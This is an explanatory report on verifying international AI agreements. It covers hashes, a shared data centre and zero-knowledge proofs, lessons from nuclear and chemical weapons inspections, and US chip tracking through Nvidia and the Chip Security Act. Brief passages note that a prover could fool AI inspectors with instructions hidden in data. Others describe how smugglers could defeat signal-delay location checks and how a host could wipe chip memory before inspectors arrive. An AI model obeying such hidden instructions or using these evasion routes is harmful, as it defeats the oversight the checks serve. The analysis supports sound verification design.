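The system is still a working draft. Some components are mature. For example, the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator used 60 devices to tap and record its network traffic. But nobody has yet built a hard-wired version of the device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, and the methods for installing and powering the equipment securely are unsettled. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors and to be ready within weeks or months, but no one has yet met either goal. The system also could not find a data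 centre that the prover never declared.

### A shared data centre

In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the prover's site, even in encrypted form. Harack and colleagues would send it, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. One shared site would be easier to protect than an auditing environment at every data centre, and the parties could inspect its equipment more thoroughly. But it would handle secrets from every party, so a single breach could do much more damage. The parties would also have to agree on a country to host the site.

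The shared data centre needs hashes or similar commitments to confirm that it has received the right data. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce them. One relies on network equipment much like Cankaya's taps. The other uses confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a record of what it ran. Some leading AI chips, including NVIDIA's H100, already have this feature, so it could spread quickly. But the H100's version is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A Chinese operator would also have to trust an American company's chip with Chinese secrets, and the American verifier would have to trust the chip even though people in the building might tamper with it.

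Harack and colleagues also suggest encrypting a newly trained model with two keys, one from each side. Neither side could read the model until it had passed its checks in the shared data centre and the verifier had released its key, so the prover could not use it early. This would also give the verifier considerable leverage, because it could hold up an expensive model by saying that the results looked inconsistent.

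In the shared data centre, the verifier could run secret tests so that the prover could not prepare for them. The prover would then have no direct way to know what the tests were measuring. A test supposedly about biological weapons might extract details of the training method. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, since twenty of them can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Harack and colleagues describe a similar risk in comparing estimates of an electricity grid, where a verifier could learn the locations of major power loads by choosing its inputs carefully. They propose research into ways of showing that a secret test does what its owner claims, but accept that such methods may never be perfect.

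They think a few years of serious work could make rules on data centre computations verifiable. In July 2025 they said researchers still needed to produce a realistic roadmap for the shared data centre, so it was at an earlier stage than the confidential computing that might feed it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier check a computation without placing any of its own machines near the data. The prover shows that it knows a secret *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *C* is a public calculation, and reveals nothing about *w* beyond what *x* and *y* already imply. For a language model, *x* could be the user's request, *w* the model's weights and *y* its answer. The verifier would learn that the weights produced the answer without seeing the weights themselves.

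The prover builds the machine that makes the proof, and the verifier checks the proof on its own computer. With many kinds of proof, any other state could check it too, which would help states that cannot afford inspectors. Some kinds begin with secret random numbers that someone has to destroy, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Other kinds don't need these secret numbers, but their proofs are larger.

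The main difficulty is the amount of computation the proofs require. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. Proving every request would be impractical, but Cankaya calculates that in a fleet of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day, 100 chips dedicated to proofs could check about 11,000 randomly chosen requests daily. If all of them passed, that would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

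This would use only 0.05% of the fleet. But 0.028% of 17 billion requests a day is nearly 4.8 million, enough for a substantial disinformation campaign. The percentage would be more reassuring for a rule against training a large model, which takes a lot of computing capacity, than for a rule against a few dangerous requests. Extrapolating from how zkLLM's computation grew on smaller models, Cankaya estimates that each proof for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computation.

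Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use decimals and round them in an order that depends on the hardware. A proof can therefore give a slightly different answer from the original computation even when the prover is honest. Statistical tests can allow for small differences, but reproducing the exact rounding inside a proof remains an open problem. Most current proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret.

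Training is much harder to prove than a single answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training takes a long time, often involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that rules based on training compute still depend on developers' own reports, because no technical method for verifying training exists. They add that recent governance studies consider zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for frontier models.

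*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids much of the computation by proving properties of the finished model rather than of the training process, so the size of the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. Its prototype measures the main operations in a language model, which is still some way from proving claims about a frontier model. The method also cannot show whether the developer exceeded a limit on training compute, because it only proves properties of the finished model.

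Repeating random parts of the training takes less computation but can expose more data. In *OVIG* (2026), a developer commits to its training records before a committee chooses which parts to check. The scheme relies on most of the committee being honest and does not keep data private during a dispute. Two companies might accept that, but rival states would probably refuse, since either could start a dispute to see the other's data.

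### What a valid proof can miss

Even a perfect proof would be only as useful as the claim it proved. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that technical verification schemes depend on shared, unexamined assumptions, which researchers use to turn complex governance problems into something a computer can check. They identify systematic fallacies in these assumptions and warn that dishonest developers could exploit the resulting loopholes while others trusted the process too much.

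A developer could give a valid proof that it ran only an approved model even if the approval depended on a weak test. Regulators may start writing rules about what can be proved instead of what can only be argued. They might then limit training compute instead of addressing the harder question of what a model can do, much as Power found auditors checking control systems instead of the work itself. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi et al., 2026) warns more broadly against "decoys" that distract from the networks of power behind AI. A government could, for instance, spend years perfecting a proof of compliance without asking who chose the rule.

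Designers could reply that the alternative is often no check at all. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 model developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. The study was small and used its own scoring system, and a secret verification scheme wouldn't necessarily help the public. But the finding suggests that rejecting narrow proofs would leave people relying on many claims they cannot check.

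Some designers share part of the criticism. Cankaya thinks total training compute reveals too little about compliance with many important rules, and wants a system that records individual computations so that software can examine how people used a model. This could close some loopholes, but it requires more judgement. A program can check whether a model is on an approved list, but it is much harder to decide whether a conversation about chemistry is dangerous. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for such decisions, though a prover might fool them with instructions hidden in the data. Paris and colleagues do not reject verification, but they want technical methods to work alongside non-technical ones.

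Narrow questions have worked well in arms control when they matched the rule. At Votkinsk, inspectors didn't need to understand Soviet strategy to tell whether a missile was a banned type. Similarly, if a rule allows only approved models to run, a matching hash can confirm that a model is the approved one. Whether it should have been approved depends on the tests available at the time and the people who interpreted them.

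## Who carries the burden and who can dispute a finding

People sometimes misinterpret tests and readings, so it matters who has to undergo inspections and who can object to the results. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, almost all inspections take place in states that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 accepts the same ban and the same inspectors.

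### Two classes of state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

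Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA apply safeguards (accounting, cameras and inspections) to all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear powers promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty provides no inspections to check either promise and sets no deadline for disarmament. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear powers, so any of the five can block an amendment that would open its own plants to inspectors.

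Some of the earliest objections came from America's allies. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes them in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community feared that inspections would disrupt their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while leaving American and British competitors undisturbed. That December, President Lyndon Johnson promised to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. These voluntary offers helped win over Japan and West Germany, and the other three nuclear powers eventually made offers too.

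A voluntary offer leaves the host with much more control over inspections than a non-nuclear state has. The US government alone decides which plants are eligible, and the IAEA then chooses among them. The government can take a plant off the list if its work becomes important for national security, and can move nuclear material out of a plant under inspection. The IAEA's budget also limits how much it can inspect. The United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear states combined, so inspecting every one would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia therefore proposed that the agency concentrate on plants with advanced designs or strong foreign competitors.

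In December 2020 the American list had nearly 300 plants, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The IAEA had selected about 20 plants in 40 years and was inspecting one, a storage vault. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), in its annual report on nuclear policy, counts ten facilities under safeguards across the five nuclear powers in 2024: three each in France and Britain, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. IAEA inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities worldwide that year (IAEA 2025).

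### India's refusal and the treaty's defence

India had not tested a nuclear device by 1967, so it could have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only as a non-nuclear state. It refused, calling the treaty discriminatory, then exploded a device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Indian critics have called the treaty nuclear apartheid. The Japan Times' *Containing chemical weapons* (2006) praises the Chemical Weapons Convention for not creating "chemical apartheid".

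Refusing to join the treaty hurt India at first, because the main suppliers restricted nuclear trade with it after its 1974 test. In 2008 they made an exception for India, and it agreed to inspections at its civilian plants. Hiroshima Prefecture lists 16 Indian facilities under safeguards, more than in the five recognised nuclear powers combined. But India decides which of its plants are civilian, and its weapons programme remains outside safeguards. It therefore got terms fairly close to those of the five powers without joining the treaty. Any government that AI negotiators ask to accept a similar cut-off date would probably study this example closely.

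Defenders of the treaty can reply that safeguards check a promise not to build nuclear weapons, and that the five powers never made this promise. If an inspector found that a French reactor was supplying plutonium for bombs, France would not be breaking the treaty, because it is allowed to make bombs. Inspections are unequal because the rule is unequal, and inspecting everyone equally would cost a great deal for little extra information.

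Non-nuclear states also gain from inspections, since each learns whether its neighbours are secretly building weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognises their right to nuclear energy. In 1995 its members chose to extend it indefinitely rather than for a limited period.

This defence explains well why states accepted the inequality, but it doesn't justify making it permanent. Many non-nuclear states accepted inspections partly in return for the promise to negotiate disarmament, and the five still have their weapons. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on the five to accept full safeguards, according to Hiroshima Prefecture.

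### One ban for every member

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention promises never to develop, keep or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it owns. But members carry unequal burdens, because inspectors go where the weapons and chemical plants are. The United States and Russia declared the largest stockpiles, and inspectors spent years watching their destruction. A member with no weapons and hardly any chemical industry has little to declare. This is nearly the reverse of the NPT, under which the states with the weapons receive the fewest inspections.

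Inspectors from the OPCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention's treaty body, regularly visit declared sites. If a member state suspects a secret site, it can request a challenge inspection under *Article IX* of the Convention. The accuser sends the request, with its evidence, to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The Council then has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes 31 votes, three quarters of the Council's full membership, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to block it. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision.

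The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It has no legal right to refuse them, but it can bargain over the perimeter, the boundary of the area they will inspect. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) explains that the state has 24 hours to propose its own perimeter, which becomes final if the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach it. The state might propose a narrow perimeter that leaves out a suspicious building, or a very wide one that gives inspectors too many buildings to search.

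A host can therefore delay an inspection for about four days. This may not matter much for chemical weapons, which can leave traces for years, but it would be ample time to wipe the memory of every chip in an AI data centre. An AI treaty that copied the procedure would need a way to preserve evidence during the delay, such as hashes that inspectors already hold.

Tucker (2002) notes in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the inspection can last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Afterwards, the accused receives the inspectors' report, has its own assessment sent to every member, and can take part in the Council's review. The Council must also consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the cost.

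### Why accusers stay away

When Greengarden wrote, 23 years after the Convention took effect, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, despite many accusations of violations. Tucker recalls that the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and that Cuba accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay.

An accuser has to give reasons for its suspicion, which could expose a spy or an intercepted phone line. It may also face a retaliatory inspection of its own sites. John Bolton, then a senior American arms control official, gave another reason to hesitate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* quotes him calling the OPCW "a very troubled organization", partly because of its management.

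An inspection that finds nothing could also make a guilty state look innocent. Suppose an accuser is 80% sure of a violation, and inspectors would find proof of a real violation 40% of the time. The chance that they find nothing is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. If they find nothing, the accuser should still think a violation 71% likely, but the accused would announce that international inspectors had cleared it. Under these assumptions, even an accuser this confident would expect to lose the public argument about two times in three.

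Members also disagree about when they may ask. According to Greengarden, China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must first exhaust every form of consultation. The European Union replies that the text encourages consultation without requiring it. The negotiating record supports this reading, because the drafters weakened "shall" to "should, whenever possible".

In April 2018 the United States, France and Britain bombed three Syrian sites after a chlorine attack in Douma killed about 43 people. They fired 76 missiles at one site, the Barzah research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017 and reported no activity that broke the Convention. The visits were not very thorough, since Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first and the inspectors did not see every area. Greengarden argues that governments confident enough to bomb the centre had enough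 information to request a challenge inspection. The strikes also show that a favourable report can offer little protection when powerful states don't believe it.

Greengarden proposes that several states make a request together, to spread the risk of retaliation, and that they rely on public evidence such as videos. For AI, random inspections would avoid much of the problem because nobody would have to accuse anyone, but undeclared sites would still require challenge inspections.

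### Counting access, burden and recourse

At a 2026 AI safety hackathon, a team coded 128 agreements from the Uppsala arms control database for access (the authority to see and inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (the weight of reporting and compliance). Access and burden rose almost together, but recourse did not keep pace with either. Bilateral agreements had more inspections and heavier obligations, while multilateral agreements had more consultation and weaker inspection powers.

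The coding is preliminary, and the definitions may explain part of the result, because one state's right to inspect is another's duty to let inspectors in, and a long, detailed treaty is likely to have more of both. The shortage of formal recourse probably matters less between equals, who can settle disputes by bargaining, as happened over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

A more serious limitation is that the study counts mechanisms without recording which states are subject to them. The NPT looks fairly mild in such a count, although most of its inspections apply to one class of members. A better version would record which states may use each mechanism and which must submit to it.

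*Trust but Quantify*, which Wan, Miars and colleagues produced at the Uppsala event in April 2026, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively states verify them. The score combines the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, how automatically inspections begin, provisions for satellites and other national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover.

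| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
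| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but danger doesn't explain the whole ranking. The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons but scores under 20, because its members never agreed on a verification protocol. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were equally able to demand strict checks and had equal reason to do so.

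This explanation fits the three American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties well but the Iran deal poorly, because Iran accepted inspections of its own nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief and did not inspect anyone else's. Strict verification may therefore come from either a bargain between equals or pressure on a weaker state. The score does not distinguish between the two, and none of its six components measures recourse.

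The ranking also depends on the weights that Wan and colleagues chose. They give the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and less to whether the inspectors are independent. Suppose one treaty scores 90 for access and 10 for independence, and another scores 60 and 80. If access counts four times as much as independence, the first treaty ranks higher, with 74 to the second's 64. If they count equally, the second ranks higher, with 70 to the first's 50. A small state that relies on independent inspectors could reasonably prefer equal weights. The team's online tool sensibly lets users change the weights.

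For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and triggered checks to be easier to adopt than deep access to systems and training data. If they are right, an AI treaty with many members could require a lot of reporting but give most members little power to inspect.

### From a finding to a veto

Recourse also depends on who acts on the inspectors' finding. A nuclear dispute can pass from the IAEA's staff to its Board of Governors, where 35 member states vote, and then to the UN Security Council. Iran's case went through all three stages.

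IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at places where Iran had declared no nuclear work. They asked Iran for explanations, and the IAEA's director-general reported to the Board that the answers were not technically credible. On 12 June 2025 the Board resolved that Iran had failed to cooperate fully. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, Iran replied that the report relied on forged documents from Israel and that it had already given inspectors access, samples and detailed information. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, the American diplomat Solomon (2025) welcomed the resolution on behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

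Iran could argue its case before the Board but could not appeal to an independent court. The IAEA's model agreement for non-nuclear states allows arbitration of many disputes, but exempts this kind of finding by the Board. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021) explains that the Board can report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those members are also the states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, so the states with the lightest inspection duties can block sanctions against themselves and their friends.

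| Stage | Who decides | What the accused state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The IAEA's inspectors and director-general | Explain, offer more access or reject particular inspectors |
| Finding of non-compliance | The Board of Governors | Argue its case and lobby the members |
| Sanctions | The Security Council | Find a permanent member willing to use its veto |
| Response | The accused state | Comply, stall or withdraw from the treaty |

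Israel and the United States bombed Iran later in June without the Council's authorisation, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA (2026) insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September Iran and the agency agreed on steps to restart inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over in November, when the Board passed another resolution against the country.

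Under the 2015 deal, a veto could not block the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained, the Council's earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany began this process, called snapback, in August 2025. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) treats the old resolutions as back in force, although Russia and China have denied that the process was valid. Snapback prevents a single ally from protecting a violator, but it also lets one hostile power punish a state that has a good defence.

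The ordinary Security Council veto protected Syria. After a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible for chemical attacks, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation. Greengarden describes how Russia and China also repeatedly blocked sanctions and a referral to the International Criminal Court. In 2024, a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement team, but a government that distrusts Washington has less reason to believe the new team's reports.

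The veto also weakens deterrence. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations, the Board would condemn 80% of the violations caught, and the Council would punish 20% of those condemned. The chance of punishment is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 14%. If the penalty were four times the gain from cheating, that chance would still be too low to deter, since the threshold is 20%. For a close ally of a permanent member, the chance may be near zero, although individual governments can still impose their own sanctions.

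### Whether AI would repeat the nuclear pattern

The hackathon team fears that an international AI agency would give most states a seat and a complaints procedure, while a few kept the power to inspect and to define compliance. This is plausible because few countries and companies have the necessary resources. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, point out that the best models need data, computing power and expert staff on a scale that favours the largest technology firms. They quote a French government commission that warned of "a one-way dependence on other countries". They also report that India wants its own "sovereign AI", but that it is uncertain whether India can build it. A treaty that closed frontier development to newcomers could therefore mean that a cut-off date excludes India again.

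States without much compute do have a forum at the UN. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew participants from nearly 170 countries, according to the human rights group ICAAD. It closed without a negotiated outcome. If the United States and China settle the important terms elsewhere, other governments could end up adopting rules they had little part in writing.

The opposing argument is that the richest states and firms would face the most inspections, because they own most of the large data centres and advanced chips and train the most capable models. If a limit on large training runs applied to everyone, inspectors would go mainly to the United States and China, much as they went to the largest stockpiles under the chemical weapons ban. A country with no large data centres would have almost nothing to inspect. The NPT exempted the nuclear powers from the rule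 that inspectors were checking, and only because of that exemption could inspections concentrate on other states.

Whether AI follows the nuclear pattern therefore depends mostly on how negotiators write the rule. If they ban a dangerous activity for everyone, the heaviest burden falls on the states most capable of that activity, but if they let existing developers continue and forbid others to catch up, it falls on the latecomers.

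Exemptions could undo much of the benefit of an equal rule. Johnson's offer in 1967 left out activities with direct national security significance, and governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI. Inspectors might then see every commercial data centre in a small country but miss the most dangerous projects in a large one. Still, the history of that offer is mildly encouraging for states without frontier developers. Japan and the Europeans won it because the treaty needed their support, so countries that make essential equipment, or whose membership would give an AI treaty credibility, may be able to bargain for a similar concession.

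Leaving an AI agreement would give a state less protection than it might hope for. A country may be able to deter its enemies by building a nuclear weapon, but developing dangerous AI systems does not protect it from those built by others. A state might still be tempted to leave for status or bargaining power, which India gained from its nuclear weapons. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal and a statement of reasons to the Security Council. That notice period could be too short for AI, because a state with large, legally built data centres could start a forbidden training run on the day it expired, whereas a state leaving the NPT might still have to build a bomb factory.

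Fair recourse would be especially important for AI because most early warnings are likely to be false when violations are rare. Automated findings can do great harm when the people affected cannot quickly contest them. ICAAD describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared annual tax records with fortnightly welfare payments and wrongly raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. Internal lawyers had warned of the problem before the scheme began in 2015, but it ended only in 2019, after a legal challenge.

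An AI treaty could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit for explanations and bar both accuser and accused from deciding whether an inspection goes ahead. It could also let the accused have a disputed computation repeated on a third party's computers before any penalty. Companies would need a right to take part because they would hold the records and might disagree with their government about revealing them. These rules would give a state without powerful allies a way to clear its name, though a state that expected a veto to protect it could still ignore the result.

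## One-sided monitoring through chip suppliers

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. To enforce the limits, it needs to know where chips go after they are sold, and it increasingly relies on Nvidia to find out. No foreign government has similar information about the chips in American data centres. A state accused of breaking a treaty can usually explain itself to the other members, but Malaysia and Singapore have no such forum when American officials suspect that chips on their territory are going to China, because the officials are enforcing US export law, which neither country agreed to.

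### Locating a chip by how fast it replies

Location verification times a chip's signed reply to a server. The signal usually travels through optical fibre, where light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the possible distance, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is within 500 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds.

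A smuggler could beat the fibre limit with radio links, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light. The 5-millisecond reply could then come from up to 750 kilometres away. But a round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen would still take about 17 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen.

The chip also needs time to compute its signature. If the whole exchange takes *t* milliseconds and the signature takes *p* of them, the chip is at most 100(*t* − *p*) kilometres from the server through fibre. Suppose the server records 27 milliseconds and its engineers believe that signing takes 20. They would conclude that the chip is within 700 kilometres. But if a smuggler has found a way to sign in 1 millisecond, the chip could be in Shenzhen. The safe assumption is that signing takes no time. The server could then show only that an honest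 but slow chip in Singapore is within 2,700 kilometres, so fast signing matters about as much as a nearby server.

Nearby borders also make it harder to tell which country a chip is in. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a server there in 1.5 milliseconds could be on either side of the border. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

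Congestion or a roundabout cable route can slow the reply from a chip that is where it should be, and a quick reply can also mislead. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, a computer in Singapore can use it to answer while the chip works in Shenzhen. The method also cannot show who is using a chip or for what. If a Chinese company rents chips in Singapore over the internet, the chips stay there and pass location tests.

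### Nvidia as the inspector

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company introduced the free tool in 2025 and will also keep visiting customers to check that its products are where they should be. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, had already reported on 6 November that providers in the region had to sign up for the tool to become official Nvidia partners.

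A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the health, integrity and inventory of the chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Fleet Intelligence combines these data with signal delays and other measurements to estimate where the chips are. Nvidia offers the tool as open source, which should help customers see what it collects from them. They can learn much less from it about how Nvidia will judge an odd reading, or when Nvidia will report one to the government.

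Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. A single supercomputer planned for the US government's Argonne laboratory will have as many. The 100,000 figure dates from when the tool was mostly optional, so it should rise, although the new requirement doesn't cover American providers.

Smugglers are unlikely to install the program on chips they mean to send to China, but the requirement makes gaps easier to notice. If Nvidia supplied 5,000 chips to a company and only 3,000 are reporting, it can ask about the other 2,000. Nvidia can only do this if it knows who received each chip, which is harder when distributors and small resellers handle the sale.

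Nvidia's accounts show that sales records can be a poor guide to where chips are. According to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of the company's revenue in its 2025 financial year, while shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. More than $21 billion of the goods billed there must therefore have gone elsewhere. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, which is legal. But an investigator who followed the invoices would look for most of these chips in the wrong country.

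A supplier acting as an inspector also has a reason to overlook smuggling, because it may lose the customers it catches. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. Senators also questioned him about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the US government is investigating for smuggling. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight"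 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The US government, which would provide this oversight, also has a financial interest in chip sales. In August 2025 it approved sales to China of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip, on condition that it receive 15% of the proceeds.

### The rule on remote access

Since location checks cannot detect whether a chip is being rented out, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a separate rule in November 2026. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. EconoTimes reports an exception for businesses with headquarters in the United States. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to access chips they could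 not legally import.

A licence lets the government ask who will use the chips before it allows their export. This moves the monitoring from machines to customers. A cloud provider in Kuala Lumpur might have to find out who owns a company that wants to rent its servers, and keep checking after the contract begins, because a harmless customer can resell its access.

Nvidia has said it will apply the rule worldwide and has asked Congress to write it into law, which the annual defence bill may do. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), says the bill would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

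### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could drop its tracking requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 and later attached it to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026, and negotiators released a text combining it with the Senate committee's version on 8 December. The combined bill includes chip-tracking requirements, and Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on it the same week. Both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it.

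The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, details the tracking provisions. Negotiators may have changed some of its terms since. The amendment would let Commerce choose from four kinds of mechanism and use different ones for different regions and companies.

| Mechanism | Who does the checking | Main weakness |
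|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | Auditors who visit the buyer | The buyer can prepare if it knows the date |
| Periodic attestations | A US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, its subsidiary, or another organisation Commerce trusts | The company may be vouching for its own chips |
| Location checks by signal delay | A trusted server | They do not show who is using the chip |
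| Other methods or combinations | Whoever Commerce accepts | Everything depends on Commerce's judgement |

If the president signed the bill with these terms on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have 210 days, until late July 2027, to recommend mechanisms to Congress. It would have to propose regulations by late September and finalize them by the end of the year. A review of possible improvements would follow by the end of 2028. Commerce could then take two more years to require them, so sellers might not have to use stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030.

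Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original bill gave Commerce only 180 days to impose the basic requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. This seems right, but Commerce could fix the problem in the regulations. A harder gap to fix is that the duty applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so chips that stay with their current owner abroad might escape it.

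The text became weaker in other ways as it moved through Congress. A House committee's version from March 2026 would have imposed the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and required companies to report chips that failed the check. Under the June amendment, Commerce only has to follow its own recommendations and may decide whether to require such reports. It may also waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other conditions are met. Much of the Act's effect would therefore depend on who runs the department.

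Commerce could only require techniques that were feasible on the day the Act became law, so industry's opinion of what is feasible could affect what Commerce can require. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

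Foster supports the bill, so his recollection alone is fairly weak evidence. But less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia made foreign neoclouds use software that estimates location partly from signal delays, so it can evidently build the basic system. The association could still be right that nobody has tested such a system against smugglers who know how it works and are trying to defeat it.

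### China's accusation of back doors

China treated chip tracking as a security threat well before Nvidia required any. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control it. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

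Nvidia denied to Beijing that its chips had hidden controls. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer also argued against building in remote shutdown switches, because hackers could learn to use them. Meanwhile, American politicians were demanding that the company keep better track of its chips.

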